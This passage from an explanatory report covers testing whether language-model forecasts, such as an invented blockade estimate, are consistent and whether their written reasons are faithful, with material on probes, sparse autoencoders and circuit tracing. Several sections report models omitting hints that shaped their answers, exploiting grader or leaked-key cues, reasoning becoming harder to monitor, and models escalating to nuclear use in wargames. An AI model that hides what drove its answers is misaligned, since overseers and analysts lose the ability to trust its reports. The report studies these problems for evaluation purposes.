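Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate contradictions that depend on the wording from those that persist. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large average gaps. GLM's gaps mostly varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's mostly persisted, so asking again would not help. Depending on the model, direct answers with large gaps were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with small gaps. This is partly arithmetic, since two figures that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A large gap is a good reason to distrust the 27%, but it doesn't show which of the two figures is wrong.

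Andrews and Sarkar combine many such checks into one measure, based on bets. Imagine that a bettor can buy or sell bets at the model's probabilities. At 27 cents for a $1 bet on a blockade and 78 cents for a $1 bet against, the bettor sells both, collects $1.05 and pays out exactly $1 whatever happens. A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book. For a list of related events, the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked is

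max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, bᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against), and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. In the port case, the profit is 5 cents on $2 of stakes, or 0.025 per dollar staked. This is also the size of the smallest correction, because taking 2.5 percentage points off each figure makes them add up to 100%. A profit of zero means the probabilities are consistent.

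Across 15 models and 14 linked events about the next day's stock returns, the average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate. The test worked equally well on returns up to ten years ahead, which nobody can score yet. However, a consistent model can still be inaccurate, since one that gave a blockade a probability of 100% and no blockade 0% would pass perfectly even if no blockade followed.

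When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt, the contradictions almost disappeared. An operator who wants a usable set of figures could do the same. But this is too easy as a test, because the model can adjust each number to fit the others. Separate sessions are better for finding out whether the 27% depends on how the question was asked.

How consistent a model's probabilities appear depends on the type of probability and the type of check. On questions about an event and its negation, *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured an inconsistency of 0.293 for one model's token probabilities and 0.122 for its stated probabilities, where zero means perfect consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied ten checks proposed by Paleka and colleagues to a small model before and after training it to forecast. Violations fell by 75% on one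 measure for questions that joined two events with "and", but rose by 46% for negations. Depending on the check, an operator who ran only one kind could have concluded that the training had made the model more consistent or less.

### Removing one source at a time

If the model passes these tests, the operator can investigate which documents the probability depends on. A language model may list its sources, but it may invent some of them, according to Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question posed by a US Air Force unit. Removing documents and checking whether the probability changes avoids this problem, because the operator decides what the model receives.

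In this invented test the model reads four documents, and each figure is the average stated probability from 20 runs.

| Documents the model receives | Probability | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 27% | |
| Without the satellite report on A's warships | 19% | −8 |
| Without the intelligence report on the recall of reservists | 26% | −1 |
| Without a news story about the same recall | 27% | 0 |
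| Without a notice of higher shipping insurance | 24% | −3 |
| Without either document on the recall | 14% | −13 |
| None | 6% | −21 |

The operator first has to allow for variation between runs. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two averages of 20 runs has a 95% margin of about 2.5 points. The effect of the insurance notice is barely distinguishable from chance, and the 1-point drop for the intelligence report could be due to chance.

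Removing one document at a time makes the satellite report look like the main influence and the recall look irrelevant. Removing both documents on the recall together shows that the recall matters most, because when only one is removed, the other still supplies the same information. The drops from the four single removals add up to only 12 points, while removing all four documents at once lowers the probability by 21. A shortfall like this is a sign that documents overlap. The operator should group documents that carry the same information before running the test, then remove one whole group at a time.

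Two reports may also matter mainly in combination. For example, one might say that A's fleet will sail on a code word, and the other that A's radio has broadcast that word. Removing either report could then eliminate their whole effect on the probability, so adding the two drops would count that effect twice.

Shapley values, described earlier for statistical models, can divide the credit between the intelligence report and the news story. With the satellite report and the insurance notice always present, the intelligence report adds 13 points if it comes before the news story and 1 point if it comes after, averaging 7. The news story adds 12 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, averaging 6. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses this method for models that answer from supplied documents. It keeps the original answer fixed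 and measures the probability of each token in that answer with different sets of documents. For larger collections, it samples about ten sets per document instead of trying every set.

Even a fair division can mislead an official. The 7 and 6 points look like support from two independent sources, but the journalist may have spoken to the same informant as the intelligence officer. The test measures how the model uses the documents, and only an analyst can find out where the information in them came from.

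A model may also answer from memory. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) explains that when a supplied document overlaps with the model's training text, an answer that agrees with the document may come entirely from training. The output looks the same either way. Suppose the operator removes a history of A's naval disputes and the answer stays at 27%. The disputes may have no influence, or the model may have already learned about them from newspapers in its training text. The paper reports differences inside the models that help distinguish answers drawn from the document from answers drawn from training, but an operator with access only to the input and output text can't see them. The 6% the model gives with no documents doesn't measure the influence of training either, because training may also affect how the model interprets the documents.

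### Changing one fact in the scenario

Removing a report on the reservists shows what the model does without that information. An official is more likely to ask what would happen if A sent the reservists home. To answer, the operator edits that fact wherever it appears, changes nothing else and runs the model again. It helps if operators first write down whether they expect the probability to rise or fall, since almost any result is easy to justify afterwards. If the probability rises when the reservists go home, the operator should find out why before anyone uses the original figure.

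Chupilkin's war study is a good example of how to test several facts together. He described five features of each decision, such as the probability of success and the number of civilian victims, as either low or high. This gave 2⁵ = 32 scenarios, and every model rated each one ten times. Each feature was high in half of the scenarios, so he could find its effect by comparing the average ratings of the two halves. The probability of success had the largest effect in 17 of the 20 models. When he added the sentence about testing, civilian victims had the largest effect in 12. Chupilkin attributes the change mainly to success and public support having less influence, rather than to civilian deaths having more.

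An operator could do the same with three facts in the port case: the recall, the weather and whether B's ally sends warships. That would take eight versions of the prompt, each run 20 times, for a total of 160 runs. The results would hold only for the exact prompt, since a sentence with no facts about the war changed the order of the influences in Chupilkin's study. Like feature attributions, the results would also describe the model rather than state A.

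The effect of the country's name is worth testing separately. Jensen and colleagues found that, in identical scenarios, models recommended nuclear threats or strikes in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. In a smaller sample, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. If the blockade forecast falls from 27% to 12% when the operator replaces A's name with an invented one, more than half of the forecast depends on what the model associates with A. An analyst who knows A can then judge whether those associations are sound.

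### Language models in simulated crises

An operator who counts blockades in generated accounts is using the model as a simulator. Researchers have studied language models in this role by having them act for countries in invented crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models of that time in wargames. All five escalated in ways that were difficult to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, Shrivastava and colleagues found in the same year that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions.

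*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games, totaling 329 turns, between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a nuclear-armed state. On every turn it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model made a concession.

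The results depended heavily on the design of the game. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the story. His program also replaced some actions at random with more aggressive ones, to represent accidents. These replacements caused two of the three cases in which a model reached all-out nuclear war.

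Later studies with different designs got different results. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave two nuclear-armed states a border dispute and let the models choose their own aims. The states avoided war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use followed only when the researchers gave that state the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let the models write their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't say which difference from Payne's games mattered.

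In the much larger study by Jensen and colleagues, with about 380,000 responses, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers on escalation. This does not directly contradict Payne's result, because Jensen and colleagues counted single recommendations, while Payne counted whole games. His games lasted almost 16 turns on average, and a small chance of nuclear use on each turn can become a large chance over a whole game.

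Some results are more stable than others. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) changed the conditions of a game and measured how often war broke out. The main effects held up across repeated games and did not depend on any single model, although the paper does not claim that every wording would give effects of the same size. This suggests that comparing two versions of a scenario may be more reliable than using the frequency of an outcome in either one. By contrast, in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), two models played a repeated game in which each could cooperate or betray the other, and describing the same strategic character in a different style cut cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0%.

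### Why a generated scenario is not yet a forecast

Few people would read Payne's 95% as the chance that a real crisis will turn nuclear, because no crisis between great powers has done so since 1945. Payne writes that such simulations need calibrating against known patterns of human reasoning. A result of 3% or 27% for a blockade is easier to believe, but the operator obtains it in much the same way. With 1,000 accounts, the sampling margin around 3% is only about 1 percentage point. As with any simulation, that margin does not cover the choices made in setting up the runs, which here include the temperature, how the prompt describes A's leaders and the objective it gives them. Any of these could move the frequency much further.

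*Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that wargames that use language models should not inform planning, policy or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. One of Matlin's concerns is that a model may both choose what a country attempts and decide what happens as a result. In the port case, the same model could write A's order to stop merchant ships and then write that B's navy gave way. If the model were mistaken about B, the error would affect all 1,000 accounts, and reading them would not reveal it.

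Generated accounts are still useful for finding possibilities that analysts have missed. Suppose that in 12 of the 30 accounts with a blockade, A uses its coastguard instead of its navy and calls the operation a customs inspection. The operator can see from these accounts that the agency has been watching only the naval harbour, even if the counts are unreliable estimates of likelihood. Analysts can look for evidence of coastguard preparations and check whether the agency's definition of a blockade covers such an operation. The assessment should not include the 3% unless the system has a record showing that frequencies produced in this way match real events.

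## Checking whether the model's written reasons are its real ones

A language model that gives a 27% chance of a blockade will usually also give reasons. In the invented port case, it might write that A has recalled its naval reservists, that insurers have raised their rates, and that A backed down in earlier disputes. Plausible reasons like these may not be faithful. Researchers mainly test this by planting an influence and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it, or by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

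### Planting a cue

In a planted-cue test, a researcher asks the model a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, who added biasing features to prompts, such as example questions whose correct answers followed a positional pattern, or an answer attributed to an authority. The features changed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their reasoning.

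In 2025, Anthropic researchers applied the method to reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time, according to Young. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is no sign of completeness. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time.

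Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 questions, and every hint for a given question pointed to the same wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. A separate AI model classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It varied greatly with the type of hint but hardly at all with model size.

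| What the hint told the model | Changed answers in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data label attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

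The two hints with the lowest rates most resemble ordinary office practice. An operator might include last month's forecast in this month's prompt, or mention what a senior colleague thinks. Either could influence the model's probability without appearing in its written reasons.

These percentages also depend on the judging method. When Young used keyword rules and a panel of three other models instead, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and one model's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in his study, almost double its score in Anthropic's. He attributes the difference partly to his more explicit hints and partly to a broader definition of acknowledgment. Comparing models within one study is therefore safer than comparing them across studies.

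Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An operator who saves only the final answer would lose most of these acknowledgments.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* applied similar tests to a small model doing forecasting, a very different task from answering multiple-choice questions. When the researchers inserted fabricated evidence, the model concealed its influence in only 2.9% of cases. But when they removed genuine articles, the written reasoning did not reflect the change in 23% of the cases where the removal had a large effect on the forecast. A model can therefore be good at disclosing planted evidence and still give an unreliable account of how it used ordinary evidence.

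### A planted-cue test in the port case

To try this on the port forecast, the operator needs a cue that carries no information about state A, such as the sentence "The minister's office is hoping for a figure of about 40%." Because the model's answers vary between runs, the operator runs the prompt 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it. Before starting, the operator decides to treat any answer of 35% or more as high, and to count a disclosure only if the reasoning says that the minister's wish affected the estimate. The numbers in this example are invented.

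| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| High answers | 2 | 42 |
| High answers whose reasoning discloses the influence | | 30 |

Of the 42 answers of 35% or more, about two would probably have been that high without the sentence, so the sentence raised about 40. In 12 of the 42, the reasoning does not disclose the sentence's influence. Even if two of those 12 would have been high anyway, the model left out a real influence about ten times. The model has failed the test, so the operator can't assume that its reasons for the original 27% are complete.

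The 30 runs that disclose the influence are also unusable as forecasts, although disclosure makes the fault easier to find. US analytic standards require assessments to be independent of politics, so a minister's hopes should not affect the probability at all.

If the reasoning had disclosed the influence in all 42 high answers, that would be good evidence that the model usually discloses a blunt written hint on this question. With only 42 cases, though, the true rate of omission could still be as high as about 7%. The test would also miss influences that the operator cannot write into a prompt as a sentence, such as whatever the model learned about A in training. Nor would a pass show that the recall of reservists mattered, or that 27% is a good estimate.

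If the sentence had produced only three high answers, the test would reveal almost nothing about the model's reasons, because the sentence would have had hardly any influence for the model to disclose. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) predicts that this will become common as models get better at resisting such cues. Resisting the cue improves the forecast, but the operator can then no longer use the cue to test the model's explanation.

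### Altering the reasoning

The second method was also developed on models that are now old. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depended on its written reasoning at all. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another experiment, they inserted a mistake into one step and had the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the model had probably reached it before writing the reasons. They call this post-hoc reasoning.

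The results varied widely by task. On three sets of fairly easy science questions, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. Difficulty may explain part of this variation, since the model answered 96% of the easiest science questions correctly without reasoning, but only 28% of the algebra problems. It does not explain all of it, because reasoning improved accuracy on a set of logic questions by only about one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other task except algebra. On most tasks, larger models produced less faithful reasoning than smaller ones.

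An operator can do the same with the port forecast if the software allows edits to the reasoning. Suppose the model's reasoning contains the calculation from the earlier consistency check, which starts from a 60% chance that A's leaders would accept a naval clash and ends at 30.6%. The operator changes the 60% to 20% and has the model continue. With the other figures unchanged, the total should be:

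0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 9% = 16.2%

If the model now answers about 16%, it is calculating the probability from the written steps. If its answer stays near 30%, the steps had little effect on its answer, however sensible they look.

### Reasoning the model needs and reasoning it adds

The algebra results suggest a distinction that *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes explicit. A model may write out its reasoning because it can't do the task otherwise, or only because it tends to, in which case it would have reached the same answer without it.

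The difference arises because most language models compute each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps they can carry out in sequence before producing a token. To build on a result from the last layer, a model has to output text and feed it back in at the first layer. In a long enough calculation, the text therefore acts as working memory, much as paper does for someone doing long multiplication.

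Written reasoning is better evidence of how the model reached its answer when the model needs that reasoning to get there, because leaving out a necessary step would probably make the answer wrong. Reasons written after the answer don't affect it, and many different paragraphs could accompany the same 27%. Such reasons may still be true, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge. A doctor may recognise a disease at a glance and then correctly name the symptom she recognised it by. But the operator would need some other test to find out whether the model's reasons are true.

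A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even when the model can't reach its answer without it. Korbak and colleagues warn that a model may do other relevant reasoning that doesn't appear in the text, and that it could in principle use words in ways people don't understand.

Forecasts may not require much written reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports that making a larger version of its forecasting model answer before reasoning largely recovered the model's eventual answer and confidence, and that the reasoning improved accuracy only slightly. These results come from one family of fairly small models, but an operator can easily check any other model. In the port case, the operator asks for an immediate number in 20 runs and compares the average with the average after full reasoning. If both are 27%, the model did not need the reasons to reach that figure. If the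 immediate answers average 12%, the reasoning made a difference, and it is worth altering individual steps to find out which mattered.

A model's written reasoning can also look sound while its forecast depends on something the reasoning doesn't mention. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares models that don't know how an event turned out with models told to forecast as if they didn't know. The gap between the two was largest for reasoning models, even though their written reasoning showed the fewest signs of the knowledge they were told to ignore. Readers can catch a wrong step in a mathematical proof, but they have no single correct line of argument to compare with a forecast's reasoning.

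Evidence from late 2026 suggests that models' written reasoning is becoming less complete. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better initial training makes models better at reasoning without writing it down, while later training can give them more control over what the written reasoning shows. An operator should therefore repeat these tests whenever the supplier updates the model, since an earlier pass may no longer apply.

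### Asking the model about its own workings

An operator could ask the model whether the insurance notice affected its forecast. The answer is useful only if the model has some access to its own computation. Researchers have begun to test this by changing a model's internal state and asking the model about it.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether several of Anthropic's Claude models could detect a change to their own internal activity. He first recorded the pattern of activity associated with a word such as "dust". He then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to say yes and name the concept, and it had to report the injection before writing the word. Otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own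 text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. Anthropic's publicly released models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so the successes were not lucky guesses. But the success rate depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept. Successful reports also often contained details that he could not verify and that the model may have invented.

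In another experiment, closer to the operator's problem, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model replied that it was an accident. When he also added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, the model replied that the word was intentional. The answer therefore depended on the model's internal state and wasn't just a plausible guess. But the second answer was still wrong, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

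Later work has found similar limits. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts, and the model detected only 242 of them in at least 32% of trials. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reviews evidence that models notice a change much more reliably than they identify it, and that the added activity can make a model more inclined to answer yes to any question. Lindsey had checked for that inclination with unrelated questions and did not find it. Some researchers think that models may only be detecting that something is abnormal. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that its model did more than translate the disturbance directly into words, but accepts that detecting an anomaly could be the first step.

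In all of these experiments, researchers planted a single concept and asked the model about it. Stating how much each of four documents contributed to a probability is harder, and models are still far from reliable at the easier task. If the model writes that the insurance notice raised its forecast by five points, the operator should treat that as a possibility to check by rerunning the forecast without the notice.

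### Why written reasoning is still useful

The strongest experimental support for using a model's stated reasons comes from Mayne and colleagues, who asked whether the reasons help someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Other AI models then tried to predict its answer to a similar question with one or two details changed, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation provides:

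gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In the port case, an analyst could try to predict whether the model will give more or less than 25% in each of 50 altered scenarios. If the analyst is right 40 times without the reasons and 43 times with them, accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, and the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, Mayne and colleagues found gains of 11% to 37%, depending on the model. A model's own explanations helped 2 to 4 percentage points more than those of a different model that had given the same answer. This small difference suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) extends this kind of test to human readers, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

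However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. The study also used situations in which models had no clear incentive to misrepresent their reasons, so its averages are weak evidence that explanations are reliable in the worst cases.

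Written reasoning can also expose errors, even if it isn't faithful. If the model writes that A has 40 warships in harbour and the satellite report lists 14, the operator can find the error in minutes. The text may also wrongly treat the intelligence report and the news story about reservists as independent, or discuss the next year when the question covers 90 days. These mistakes are good reasons to rerun the forecast, whether or not they affected the number. The operator learns less from a text without mistakes, because the model may have made one that it did not write down.

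Reviewers can also assess the argument on its merits. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scores the reasoning behind forecasts on its choice of sources, its use of evidence, how well it combines that evidence, whether the probability follows from the argument, and whether it recognises uncertainty. An AI model did the scoring, and people rated 170 of the forecasts without seeing its scores. Their ratings differed from the model's by less than half a point on average, on a scale that goes up to 4. Scores like these can distinguish a carefully argued forecast of 27% from a poorly argued one.

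An analyst who checks the model's argument and finds it sound can use it in the assessment, as they might use a colleague's point. The analyst should then present it as their own reason for thinking a blockade unlikely but possible. They should not claim that the system used this argument to reach 27% unless the operator has tested that separately.

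## Looking inside the model

The tests described so far use only a language model's input and output text. Researchers with access to the model itself can also examine the numbers it computes in between. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, known as activations. The model used these activations to produce its answer of "27%", but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent, so researchers have developed tools for interpreting them.

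### Reading confidence with a probe

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small formula that researchers fit to a model's activations without changing the model. To build one that estimates confidence, they run the model on thousands of questions whose answers they know and record its activations each time. They then find the weights that best separate the right answers from the wrong ones. If x is the list of activations, the probe's estimate is

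p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and w · x means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Suppose a model has two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and b is −0.3. The total is 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4, which the formula converts to about 60%.

That figure is the chance that the model's answer is right, not the chance of a blockade. In the invented port case, a stated probability of 27% amounts to answering "no blockade" with 73% confidence. If the probe gives that answer a 60% chance of being right, the model is probably overconfident, and the chance of a blockade is closer to 40%.

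*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested probes on the small forecasting model discussed earlier, using questions that mostly came with five news articles. The best probe measured how activations varied together across the text. Its confidence differed from the model's accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on average, while the model's stated confidence differed by 9.3. When the model's stated confidence was 93%, for example, it was right only 70% of the time.

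However, the probe was no better than the stated confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, both gave the right answer the higher score about 76% of the time. The probe's advantage came from correcting overconfidence. An operator with enough past results could do much of that without access to activations, by treating a stated 93% as 70%. In a separate test on mathematics problems, one model's stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe after this kind of correction.

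The results were more favourable to probes for two larger GLM models, with the average gap falling from 28.7 to 5.4 points for one and from 25.5 to 10.2 for the other. For the second, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe was also clearly better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But probes are less reliable on unfamiliar questions. When the researchers tested the small forecaster's probe on questions from Al Jazeera, which are probably closer to the port case than its training questions, its average gap rose to 14 points. The gap for the model's stated confidence was larger, at 17.8 points.

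Other studies find information about uncertainty in activations. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trained probes on models that grade other models' answers. On tasks with objectively correct verdicts, the probes were better calibrated than every alternative tested. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) used only eleven measurements of how activations change from layer to layer. These identified likely errors better than the probability of the model's top answer in 41 of 45 combinations of model and dataset. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which a probe could estimate uncertainty immediately after the question, before the model began its answer.

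Simpler methods sometimes do as well as probes. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict when a model would be sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe scored 0.760 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens scored 0.727. With only 135 groups of problems, that difference could easily be due to chance. If the supplier discloses token probabilities, an operator should therefore try the simpler measure first.

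Probes can also help to check written reasoning. As described earlier, removing a news article in the forecasting study sometimes changed the forecast but not the reasoning. In 78.5% of these 107 cases, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast. The operator in the port case would learn most of this from the document test alone. A probe also shows only that the activations contain some information, which the model may not use in its answer.

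### Breaking activations into features

A probe detects only what its builders trained it to detect. To find out what else the activations represent, researchers need to divide them into parts that people can recognise. People can seldom interpret a single activation on its own, because each usually helps to represent many unrelated things. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have units.

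A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. If h is the list of activations,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + c

Each d is a pattern, each f measures how strongly that pattern is present, and c is a constant. Writing ĥ for the sum on the right, a common version of the training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

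The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises using many patterns at once, so most of the f values are zero for any one token. Researchers call the patterns features. They label a feature by collecting passages in which it is strongly active. If a feature responds to stories about call-ups in several countries, they might label it "military mobilisation". The label is an interpretation, and the feature may also respond to things that are not apparent from the passages.

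In the port case, the active features could suggest a factor nobody had thought to test. For example, a feature for naval exercises might be active when the model processes the satellite report, even though the written reasoning never mentions exercises. The operator could then add evidence for or against an exercise and see whether the probability changes.

Hopes for sparse autoencoders fell in 2025 after several disappointing results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the features helped detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used in training. The features did worse than ordinary linear probes, and the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could match sparse autoencoders at tasks such as identifying misleading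 correlations and poor-quality data.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the DeepMind experiment did not test whether the features describe a model well. He argued that even a perfect set of features might not help a probe with unfamiliar prompts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision also reflected failures on other practical tasks and faults in the features, such as missing concepts. Both sides saw some value in using features to generate hypotheses. That is also the most sensible use of features in the port case, because an operator who already knows what to look for can train a probe or edit the documents instead.

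### Tracing an answer through a substitute model

A list of features does not show how they combine to produce an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, described a way to find out, which they developed on an 18-layer model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The method has five steps:

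1. Researchers train a substitute for the parts of the model that process information within each token. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They run one prompt and add "error nodes", which make up the difference between the substitute and the original. Nobody can interpret these nodes.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature influences other features and the next token. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the route from the prompt to the answer.
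4. They remove the weakest connections and group related features by hand.
5. They return to the original model, suppress or replace a group of features, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The fifth step is an intervention, and without it a graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. In one example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model might have memorised the association between the two cities, or it might have first worked out that the state was Texas.

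The graph showed two routes from Dallas to "Austin". In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for a capital city to produce "Austin". The other was a direct connection. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that led it to name a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals.

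They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The researchers had changed only the intermediate step, and the model gave the answer that the graph implied. This is stronger evidence than making the model fail, since many kinds of damage can spoil an answer.

The addition example also shows why a model's own account can mislead. Claude 3.5 Haiku used two routes at once to add 36 and 59. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the standard method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That method is correct, but it differs from the one in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain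 addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately.

A medical example comes closer to an intelligence judgment. The researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver results, and asked the model which other symptom to check. Its answer was visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. The pregnancy contributed most to those features, followed by the blood pressure. Features for gallbladder disease were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder disease.

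An operator would like a similar account of the port forecast, with the main hypothesis, the evidence that supported it and the alternative that came second. But the medical case was a textbook one, and Lindsey and colleagues chose it because the method had worked. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model did.

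The method also doesn't explain attention, the mechanism in a language model that determines how much each earlier token affects the current one. The graphs copy the attention pattern from the original model. A graph could therefore show an operator that the recall of reservists raised the probability of a blockade, but not why the model gave more attention to the recall than to a report that A's navy was short of fuel.

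A substitute can also give the right answer through different steps from those the original model uses. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines the type of substitute that Lindsey and colleagues used, in a toy model whose workings the researchers already knew. The substitute rewrote multi-step calculations as sums of single-step ones. In the geography question, this error would hide the role of Texas and show only the direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Interventions on the original model give some protection, because replacing Texas with California would have no predictable effect if the model never used Texas.

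### Describing activations in words

Newer methods try to spare the researcher much of this interpretation by producing a description in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One copy, V, turns a list of activations into a few short paragraphs. The other, R, has to reconstruct the activations from those paragraphs alone. The training minimises the average value of

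‖h − R(V(h))‖²

A description that leaves out important information makes the reconstruction worse. The researchers report the share of the variation in the activations that R recovers:

1 − average ‖h − R(V(h))‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average list of activations. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

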